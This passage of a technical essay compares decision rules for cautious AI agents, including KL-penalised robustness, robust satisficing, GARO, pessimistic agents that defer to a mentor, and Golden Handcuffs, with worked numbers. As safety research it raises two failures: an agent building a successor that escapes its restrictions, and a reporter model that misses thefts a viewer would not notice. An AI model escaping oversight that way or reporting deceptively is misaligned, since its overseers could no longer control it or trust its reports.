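| 200 | 0.25 | 0.94 | B |
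| 100 | −4.3 | 0.88 | B |
| 10 | −61.7 | −0.2 | status quo |
| Near zero | −80 | −4 | status quo |

As the penalty λ rises, the imaginary opponent stays closer to the models, and the scores of A and B approach their maxmin values of 4 and 1. As λ falls to zero, the opponent can move all the probability to the worst outcome with almost no penalty, and the scores approach −80 and −4. The agent picks A if λ is above about 241, B if it is between 12 and 241, and the status quo if it is below 12.

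The next table compares the guarantee for A with A's true value.

| True failure chance of A | Divergence from model 1 | True value | Guaranteed at λ = 400 | Guaranteed at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 4 | 2.2 | −4.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.0 | −4.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.061 | −10 | −22.2 | −10.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.310 | −30 | −121.9 | −35.3 |

The true failure chance in the example is 0.30, and the guarantee holds at both values of λ. At λ = 400 the agent chooses A and loses 10 on average, which is within the guaranteed bound. At λ = 100 it chooses B.

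No single value of λ gives the best guarantee at every distance. The higher value is better when the truth is near the set, and the lower value is better when it is far away. For a failure chance of 0.30, the best λ is about 123, which gives a guarantee of exactly −10. A hard margin of the same KL divergence would give the same floor, so a designer who knew the distance would gain nothing by using a penalty instead. Far from the set, the guarantee can be useless. At λ = 400 and a failure chance of 0.50, it is −121.9, but A can never lose more than 80.

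### The veto returns at a low price

Under the unanimity rule, a single model that predicts disaster could block an untried action for ever. Here the agent still considers such models but adds a penalty for their distance from the set. A distribution under which A always fails has a divergence of log(1/0.16), or 1.83, from model 1. At λ = 400 the penalty is 733, so this distribution's term in the minimum is −80 + 733 = 653, which is too high to affect the score. It could bring the score below zero only if λ were under about 44.

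Milder distributions block A much sooner. At λ = 100, the distribution that sets A's score puts the chance of failure at 0.34. A's score is negative at any λ below about 189, so the designer's choice of λ determines whether A is blocked.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that a rule that leaves the status quo cannot guarantee against expected loss in every environment. An agent with a high price can leave the status quo because its guarantee allows losses.

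Adding a model to the set never raises a score if λ stays the same. In a 2021 draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that a larger set may also reduce the fear of misspecification, which would justify a higher λ. Even with λ fixed, a larger set can improve the guarantee. Adding the fourth model, which puts A's failure chance at 0.25, lowers A's score at λ = 400 from 2.2 to −7.4. But if the true failure chance is 0.30, the truth is now much closer to the set, so the guarantee rises from −22.2 to −10.0.

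A designer who wants a guarantee against the status quo has to be careful about what the agent scores. Suppose the status quo pays 15 or −5 with equal probability, and an alternative always pays 4. At λ = 20 the status quo scores only 2.6, so the agent switches to the alternative and loses 1 on average, even if its model is exactly right. To prevent this, the agent can apply the formula to the gain from switching, which is −11 or 9 here. The average gain is −1 and the score is lower still, so the agent keeps the status quo. The guarantee then becomes

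true gain ≥ score of the gain − λ × D(t).

### Outcomes that every model rules out

In the earlier example of a drug that blinds 2 patients in 100 a year later, every model gives blindness zero probability, so D(t) is infinite and the guarantee is empty, however slowly it weakens with distance.

This follows from the first condition in the list above, because an agent that ignores differences its models consider impossible can't guard against them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping the condition allows other measures of distance. Suppose the designer prices total variation distance instead, and A could cause the unlisted loss of 1,000 considered earlier, so that its range is 1,020. At a price of 1,020, A's score is 4, and its true value is at least

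4 − 1,020 × e,

where e is the total variation distance. If e is 0.001, the guarantee is about 3. But someone has to know that the loss can't exceed 1,000.

The designer could also keep KL divergence and give the unlisted loss a small probability in every model. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, A's expected value under model 1 falls from 4 to 3. At λ = 400, A's score falls from 2.2 to −2.3, and the agent rejects A. The score is this sensitive to a small probability because the formula weights each loss exponentially.

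### Allow larger violations further from the set

In operations research, Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors proposed a similar method, the "globalised robust counterpart", which uses two sets. The inner set contains the normal range of conditions, and the outer set contains everything physically possible. A decision must meet its requirement throughout the inner set. Elsewhere in the outer set it may violate the requirement, and the violation allowed grows with distance from the inner set. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) applies this idea to sets of distributions.

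This could help the hospital that limits the risk of liver failure to 0.5% and had to refuse every drug once it added a margin of 0.01. Suppose it now lets the risk exceed the limit by 0.8 times the distance from its models. At the edge of the margin, the limit is then 1.3%. A drug's risk there can be one percentage point above the prediction, so the hospital accepts drugs with a predicted risk of up to 0.3%, but it has to tolerate a true risk of up to 1.3%.

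Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Samples*, measure distance between outcomes instead of distributions. One of their methods takes a core set of typical data and reduces the loss from each outcome outside it, with larger reductions for outcomes further away. They argue that it is reasonable to give these outcomes less influence because they are very improbable. This seems risky for a cautious agent, because a rare disaster is likely to lie far from the typical data, so its loss would be reduced the most.

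### Choose a target instead of a price

Long, Sim and Zhou's "robust satisficing" starts with a result that the designer would consider good enough. It then looks for the action whose shortfall grows most slowly as the truth moves away from the prediction. In terms of values, it finds the action with the smallest k such that

V_t(a) ≥ target − k × distance of t from the prediction, for every possible t.

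This k measures how fragile the action is. If the distance is KL divergence from model 1, k is the lowest weight on the divergence at which the action's score reaches the target. For a target of 0.5, k is about 213 for A and 25 for B, so the agent picks B. For a target of 2, k is about 358 for A, and B can't reach the target even if model 1 is exactly right. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) gives such an action infinite fragility. The agent picks B for any target between 0 and about 0.95. Higher targets, up to 4, lead it to pick A, which is the more fragile action at the lower targets.

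Recoveries or costs are easier to discuss than a penalty per unit of divergence. But satisficing may not produce decisions that differ from maxmin's. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) prove in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that, under some convexity conditions, at least one of the best satisficing decisions is also a maxmin decision for a hard margin of some size. In one of their examples, a planner locating a delivery hub accepts a cost 4% above the predicted minimum. Maxmin would choose the same location with a margin of radius 0.1.

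*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites experiments in which satisficing generally did better than maxmin when the researchers chose both the target and the margin by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data held back from the fitting. Where Kurtz and van Parys's conditions hold, a maxmin agent with the right margin could have made the same decision, so any advantage of satisficing would have to come from a good target being easier to find than a good margin.

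### Stay close to the best choice at every distance

Kurtz and van Parys propose a method, GARO, for predictions that are usually accurate but have no useful error bound, as with many machine learning systems. For each margin of error, they define a decision's "adversarial regret" as its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could achieve at that margin. GARO chooses the decision that keeps this regret small at every margin in a range.

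The next table applies the idea to actions A and B, with the three original models and margins measured in total variation distance. Each action's regret is the best floor minus that action's floor.

| Margin | Best floor | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (A) | 0 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 (B) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 (status quo) | 11 | 0.5 |

Over this range, B's regret never exceeds 3 and A's reaches 11, so GARO picks B. The designer doesn't have to choose one margin, but GARO would pick A if the range ended below about 0.067.

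In general, GARO finds the smallest α for which

worst-case cost at margin r ≤ lowest possible worst-case cost at r + α × φ(r)

for every r in the range. The designer chooses the function φ, which sets how quickly the permitted regret grows with the margin. If φ is always 1, the regret has one fixed limit. If φ equals the lowest possible worst-case cost, the limit is a percentage of that cost. The guarantee applies at whatever distance the truth turns out to be, as long as it is within the range. Kurtz and van Parys don't promise that α will be small. A large α means that no decision stays close to the best one at every distance.

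One test of GARO used a purchasing problem with 50 items, in which the buyer has to reach a required total as cheaply as possible without knowing the prices. Each run simulated 5,000 price lists and used four fifths of them to make the decision. With normally distributed prices, most versions of GARO gave a better balance between average and worst-case cost than the other methods. Satisficing came close, but its results were sensitive to the choice of target.

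With heavy-tailed prices, where a few are extremely high, the results depended on φ. A fixed limit on regret gave nearly the lowest worst-case cost of any method. Letting the limit grow quickly with distance gave very low average costs but higher worst-case costs than most other methods. A cautious agent should therefore not let the limit grow too quickly.

Kurtz and van Parys also found that the maxmin margins that gave the best results were so small that the sets contained none of the simulated price lists. They conclude that the maxmin guarantee was useless in practice, which is true for the cost of a single purchase. But the same sets could still contain the true average prices, because the average of thousands of price lists varies far less than any one list. The guarantee would then hold for the expected cost.

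### How to choose the price

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat λ as a measure of how much a person fears misspecification. Their theory can show that one person is more cautious than another, but it doesn't specify how cautious either should be.

A designer could choose the KL penalty strength that works best on new data. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) studies how this strength affects performance outside the original sample, in order to set it from data. This works for errors that show up in the available data, but a rare harm that never occurred there would not affect the chosen strength.

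Another option is to estimate the distance. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses errors in past predictions to turn a measure of fragility into a probability of missing the target. For example, if k is 25 and the distance is at most 0.01 in 95% of cases, the result falls short of the target by at most 0.25 in 95% of cases. Like SafeCommit, this method requires future cases to resemble past ones.

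Hansen and Sargent propose guarding against model errors that a statistical test could easily miss. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) takes a similar approach. The designer chooses an error rate and protects the decision against every alternative for which a test between it and the model would be wrong at least that often.

Suppose an agent has records of 100 past uses of A. At λ = 400, the distribution that sets A's score has a failure chance of about 0.20. The best test for distinguishing that from model 1's 0.16 would be wrong about 32% of the time. At λ = 100, the failure chance is 0.34 and the test would be wrong only about 2% of the time. If the designer chooses an error rate of 10%, λ is about 160, A scores −0.8, and the agent rejects it. With 1,000 records and the same error rate, λ rises to about 470, A scores 2.5, and the agent takes it.

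An agent can reasonably become less cautious as its records grow if they come from the conditions in which it will act. A true failure chance of 0.30 would be obvious after 1,000 uses. But if conditions have changed since the records were collected, a long record makes the agent less cautious without making the model any more accurate. The calibration in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* doesn't use the observed data, so unlike Lanzani's rule, it wouldn't make the agent more cautious when the model starts to fit badly.

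If nobody has tried an action, a test could miss every alternative model of its effects, unless the designer assumes some link to other actions. To guard against all of these alternatives, the designer would have to set the penalty on distance from the set to zero, and the agent would then reject any untried action that could turn out worse than the status quo.

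## Rest the safety claim on the structure of the set and a trusted fallback

A designer cannot learn from data how heavily to penalise distance from the models when nobody has tried an action. The designer can instead make a narrower guarantee, that the agent will never be the first to do something. Michael Cohen and co-authors have proved guarantees of this kind for agents that can hand a choice to a mentor. The proofs depend mainly on how the designer builds the model set, and large parts of them hold in any true environment.

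### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's maxmin agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Its models can depend on the whole history, so it doesn't assume that any situation will ever recur. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weight of every model by Bayes's rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a share β, for example 95%.
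3. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across the kept models is highest. That lowest figure is the plan's pessimistic value.
4. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what this mentor would earn in this world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action.
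5. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

The designers have to keep every real reward above some small positive number, so that a reward of zero occurs only in the agent's models.

An event here is any condition that an action can complete, such as "someone has prescribed drug X". The bound given earlier for this agent, with r = 1 − β, implies that if β is close enough to 1, the agent is very unlikely ever to be the first to complete a given event. The designers only need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event, because the model set must contain every model that a computer can run within a similar limit. They don't have to describe the event or know which events would be harmful.

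It follows that if a computer can easily recognise the actions the mentor would never take, the agent very probably never takes them either. The agent also very probably sees nothing to gain from causing a new event, because any plan that causes one has a pessimistic value of zero from that moment on.

### Where the proof needs the truth

The proof uses an event-punishing variant of the true environment, which predicts a reward of zero for ever once event E has happened.

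1. The variant belongs to the model set, because checking for E adds little computation.
2. Until E happens, the variant and the true environment give the record the same probability. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at its starting value, c.
3. With high probability, the weight of the true environment never falls far below its starting value.
4. The variant's weight therefore also stays above some floor. The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β, so if 1 − β is no higher than the floor, the agent always keeps the variant.
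5. Under the variant, any plan that begins by causing E is worth zero. If another plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor chooses.

Only step 3 needs the true environment to be in the set. It uses the same kind of inequality that kept the true theory in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. No such inequality protects a false model, so its weight can fall below every cut-off, as the low model's did in the coin example. The other steps work for any model in the set and its variant, true or false.

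### A finite set doesn't need the truth

Suppose the set has N models, including a variant that punishes E for each model that doesn't already do so. The weights add up to 1, so the leading model always has a weight of at least 1/N, even if every model is false. Suppose also that each variant starts with at least c times the weight of the model it copies, where c is at most 1. Until E happens, the leading model's variant then has a weight of at least c/N. If

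β > 1 − c/N,

the agent always keeps that variant, and step 5 applies. If the leading model is itself a variant that punishes E, the agent keeps it anyway. The agent therefore never causes E first, whatever the true environment is, and this is a certainty, not a high probability. With ten original models, ten variants and equal starting weights, β has to be above 95%.

A better count removes N from the condition. Any variant that punishes E is enough to block it, so the designer can add up their weights. If each variant starts with exactly c times the weight of its original, the variants together hold a share c/(1 + c) of the total weight until E happens, however the weight moves among the originals. The agent can't leave them all out if

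1 − β ≤ c/(1 + c).

With equal weights, a β of 50% is enough, whether there are ten original models or infinitely many.

To cover k events, the designer can give each original k variants, one for each event, all with the same weight as the original. As long as real rewards stay above zero, each variant drops out once its event has happened, and the condition becomes β ≥ k/(k + 1). There are about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits, so covering every event that one of them can recognise requires 1 − β to be below about 1 in 2 million. A computer can generate these variants without anyone knowing which events are harmful. If the designer could list the harmful events, they could simply forbid them.

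As with Berk's result, at least one model must give the record a nonzero probability. The designer can program the agent to leave every later choice to the mentor if an outcome occurs that every model ruled out.

### One demonstration lifts the veto

The earlier coin example shows what this protection covers. The agent had a low and a high model of a fair coin, dropped the low one, and began to take a losing bet. Suppose each model also has a variant in which the first bet is punished, with equal starting weights and a β of 80%. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, a win pays 1, a loss pays 0.1 and not betting pays 0.64, which leaves the break-even point at 60% heads.

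After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the high model and its variant each have a weight of about one half. The agent keeps both, so it doesn't bet on its own. But if the mentor bets once, the reward is 0.1 or 1. Both variants predicted zero, so they drop out. The agent is left with the high model and starts taking the losing bet.

Variants for narrower events would prevent some of this. If a doctor has already prescribed a new drug to a patient with healthy kidneys, a variant that penalizes "drug given to a patient with kidney disease" still stops the agent from being the first to give it to such a patient. But narrower events take longer to describe, so the designer has to include more variants and raise β.

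Delayed harms are also a difficulty, because the theorem covers only events that an action completes at once. In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen points out that "an action that will probably cause E later" is also an event, but recognising it may take more computation than recognising E itself. With the drug that blinds some patients a year after treatment, recognising a harmful prescription requires a prediction, but recognising the first prescription of the drug is easy, so the agent leaves the first one to the mentor. If the mentor is a doctor who doesn't know the danger and prescribes the drug, the agent may then prescribe it too.

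### A mentor can complete what the agent began

In another example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a reward of 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however high β is.

Suppose an observer watches these choices and asks whether they come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure of a bias. With this agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. But the safety theorem implies that if β is high, the agent very probably doesn't make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. So the mentor usually makes that choice, with an ordinary coin toss, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close.

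A mentor who would be safe when working alone can therefore complete a harmful event after taking over from the agent.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar result without the maxmin rule. Its agent averages over models that allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. An agent that expects rewards close to the maximum therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor chooses the action whenever the average value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower.

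Suppose the agent gives probability p to a permanent reward of −L from now on. Since it can expect at most 1 otherwise, the value of its plan is at most

1 − (L + 1)p.

This reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in a mentor.

The safety proof shows that p can't be too small after something new has happened. It uses a universal prior, which is the distribution over environments that results from running endless random bits as a computer program. The steps are:

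1. A fixed share s of these random programs begin with an instruction that splits the remaining bits into two programs.
2. One of the two simulates an ordinary environment, and the other reads the history as it grows.
3. While the reading program continues, the agent gets the simulated rewards. If the reading program halts, the reward is −L for ever.
4. The simulated environment is itself random, so it fits the record exactly as well as the prior as a whole does. The record therefore doesn't count against the combined programs before they halt.
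5. The probability of a permanent −L from now on is at least s multiplied by the chance that a random program halts after reading exactly the record so far.

Ebtekar and Cohen call that last chance the stopping probability. It is high when a short program can pick out the present moment, for example "halt when someone first prescribes drug X". If the shortest program that recognises an event has K bits, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does, provided that

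L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each additional bit in the description of the event doubles the L that the agent needs.

None of these steps involves the true environment. The paper's definition of the agent assumes that the true environment is in the prior, but the safety proof never uses this assumption. The universal prior also gives every finite record some probability, so Bayes's rule can always be applied. As with the weights added up above, the safety comes from a group of event-punishing models whose share of the prior doesn't shrink until their event happens. Cohen and Hutter's proof follows a single variant of the true environment, so their bound also depends on the true environment's starting weight.

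The new guarantee also covers more than the first occurrence. The agent can cause an event for the nth time only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K + C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences. One careless demonstration no longer lifts the veto, but a useful new action also takes longer to become available.

The stopping probabilities at successive moments of one history add up to less than 1, because a program can halt only once. In any environment, the agent therefore has to call a mentor for this reason at fewer than L + 1 moments. It may also call one for other reasons, such as its models wrongly predicting disaster, but the limit on those calls depends on the truth.

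### Good performance still depends on the truth

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of asking the mentor tends to zero. Both results require the true environment to be in the model set and the mentor's policy to be in a similar set of mentor models. The key step is that the predictions of all the models the agent keeps come to match the true environment under the agent's current behaviour. This can fail if the true environment is not in the set. In the coin example, a mentor who discovers that the coin is fair would stop betting after one try, but the agent would continue and lose.

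Ebtekar and Cohen prove more precise performance results, and these too depend on the true environment's starting weight, w. The expected number of steps at which a low value brings in a mentor is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor. If L is 999, γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, this is about 7 million steps. If the truth is missing, w is zero and there is no limit, so the agent may go on calling a mentor for ever. It would still be as safe as the theorem promises, but it might be of little use.

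They also show that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks to zero. This bound also contains ln(1/w), and one of its terms grows with the cube of L, so increasing L to cover more complicated events weakens the performance guarantee considerably.

The agent also hands control to mentors at random times, to learn what they can do. At step t, it starts a handover with probability t^(−1/3), and the handover lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ at 0.99, a handover that starts after a million steps lasts about 230 steps, so mentors make roughly 70% of the choices. Their share is still about 26% after a billion steps and about 4% after a trillion. It does go to zero in the limit, as the paper says, but a human mentor could not wait that long. A shorter planning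 horizon would reduce the mentors' share.

### The price is a veto on everything new

The event-punishing variants are the disaster models that caused the total veto described earlier. Here the designer includes them deliberately and relies on the mentor to lift the veto by demonstrating new actions. These agents are guaranteed only not to be the first to cause an event. A familiar action can still lead to a loss, so the guarantee is consistent with the earlier proof that no rule can leave the status quo and still rule out an expected loss in every environment.

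The veto applies equally to good and bad events. In Ebtekar and Cohen's example, the agent can't be the first to achieve an outcome that is simple to recognise but takes more skill than any mentor has. A hospital agent of this kind would never discover a cure by trying a treatment that no doctor had used.

In familiar situations, the agent can still improve on its mentor, as it did when the mentor chose by tossing a coin. Cohen and Hutter think people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and they expect that an agent with a β of 99% could exploit many of these patterns. This argument is informal, because their theorem guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor.

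Safety then depends on the mentor. The mentor must choose a safe action whenever the agent hands over, including in situations that the agent's earlier actions created, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible this is. They also worry that the agent might build a successor that lacks the same restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop. Launching such a successor would be a new event, so the theorem would cover it if a short enough program could recognise it. Recognising the launch may be difficult if the mentors often launch harmless programs that look similar.

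In the post introducing his and Hutter's agent, Cohen acknowledges that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for people to trust it. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that such an agent might always defer to the mentor. He compares it to proposals for limiting an AI system's overall impact, where it is also unclear whether one general method can rule out every catastrophe and still leave the system useful.

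### Ways to reduce the price

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a version of the agent that developers could train. A component called the adversary learns a model of the world that makes the predicted rewards as low as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then practises inside this model. Allowing a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic, much as a higher β does.

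Suppose the developers want an agent that doesn't lie, so they provide data in which every lie gets the lowest reward. In the most probable model, perhaps only lies that people can detect get the lowest reward, but the adversary can choose a model in which all lies do. The agent can try subtle lies inside that model and learn to avoid them. This works only if the adversary's training finds such a model.

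Cohen offers several replies to the objection that an adversary could find a plausible disaster in every action:

- More data can show that some actions are harmless, so the adversary can no longer predict disaster from them. Cohen adds that an agent with a mentor will reach at least the mentor's performance. The first point holds for any true environment, but the second relies on the theorem that needs the truth in the set.
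- The agent can be pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and average over its models on everything else. Cohen's example of something to average over is the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would remove many pointless vetoes, but also the protection against harms that nobody thought to ask about.
- The designers can look for ways to make bad models more complicated, and then reduce the agent's pessimism until those models are out of the adversary's reach. The safety claim would then assume that the models that predict real dangers are simpler than the ones the designers want to exclude.
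- An agent that is too pessimistic would fail gracefully, by doing too little. This is convincing if the mentor can do the job alone, but less so if people have come to depend on the agent.

The same post applies pessimism to an alarm. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a second model, the reporter, has to state whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on videos they have labelled. The reporter may learn to report the AI system's actual knowledge, or it may learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. In the second case, it would miss a theft that would fool a viewer.

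Cohen suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them indicates that the diamond is gone, so one honest reporter is enough. An unnecessary veto also does less harm here, because a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than a missed opportunity. But the evidence on reward models suggests that reporters trained on the same labels could all make the same mistake, and then no alarm would sound.

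### When the predictor is only approximate

No computer can compute the universal prior exactly, so any real version of Golden Handcuffs would have to use an approximation, such as a trained neural network. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies how much of an ideal agent's behaviour is preserved when it uses such an approximation. The network is trained on data from one policy, but an agent that plans with it may choose actions that this policy rarely took.

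Let η be the total KL divergence, in bits per episode, between the ideal predictor and the network on the training policy's own behaviour. For rewards that add up to between 0 and 1 per episode, Suwandi proves that the network's error in valuing any plan is at most

δ(c) + √(0.35 × c × η).

The designer can choose any c of at least 1. The term δ(c) is the probability that the plan reaches a point it visits more than c times as often as the training policy did. If η is 0.001, c is 10 and δ(c) is 2%, the error is at most about 8% of the full range. Suwandi shows that the bound needs both terms. The bound measures only the distance from the ideal predictor, so any error that predictor makes about the world must be added.

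A planner tends to select actions whose reward the network overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, say 20 times. One sequence of choices has an average reward of 1/4, but the network predicts 3/4. Every other sequence has an average reward of 1/2, which the network predicts correctly. Random behaviour in training produces the bad sequence about once in a million episodes, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner chooses the bad sequence and gets 1/4 less on average than it would from any other.

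Golden Handcuffs is especially sensitive to such errors because its range of rewards is so wide. Suppose L is 999, and the ideal predictor gives a 0.2% probability to permanent disaster and otherwise expects a reward of 1. The value is −1, so the agent calls a mentor. If the network instead puts the probability of disaster at 0.1%, the value is 0 and the agent acts. The KL divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.0006 bits.

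Suwandi proves that the approximate agent makes the same decision about calling a mentor as the ideal one if the ideal value is far enough from the threshold. The required distance is L + 1 times the error bound, plus any error in the planning itself. When the ideal agent acts without a mentor, its value lies between −1 and 1, so it is at most 2 above the threshold. With L at 999, the condition can then hold only if the error bound is below 0.2%. That requires η to be below about a millionth of a bit per episode, even if the plan never reaches a badly covered point at c = 10. A designer could instead raise the threshold by the required distance to ensure that the agent calls a mentor whenever the ideal one would. But if the error bound is 0.2% or more, the agent then always calls a mentor.

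The guarantee is weakest in unusual situations. If the training policy reached a situation in one episode out of 1,000, the KL divergence from there on can be up to 1,000 times η. If it never reached the situation, there is no guarantee. Suwandi also shows that two kinds of rarity can multiply when the record has already revealed which environment the agent is in. For example, if the true environment has a weight of 1% and the training policy takes a certain action in 1% of episodes, the network's errors after that action can count up to 10,000 times as much as they did in training.

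Even perfect agreement about when to call a mentor doesn't make the approximate agent safe. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments and one choice:

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Ideal value | Network's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | slightly above 0.5 |

Neither agent calls a mentor, because both do so only if the best value is zero or lower. The ideal agent breaks the tie by taking action 0, and the approximate agent takes action 1. If environment 1 is the true one and a reward of zero counts as failure, the ideal agent never fails and the approximate agent always does, however small the network's error. The results are reversed if environment 2 is the true one, so the approximate agent is no worse on average.

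Suwandi notes that the example doesn't refute Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions. Neither environment in the example is an event-punishing variant, whereas the universal prior assigns some probability to disaster after any simple new event. That probability restrains the ideal agent between calls to a mentor. A trained network would have to preserve it, but real data contain no rewards of −L, so the developers would have to add artificial ones to the training data.
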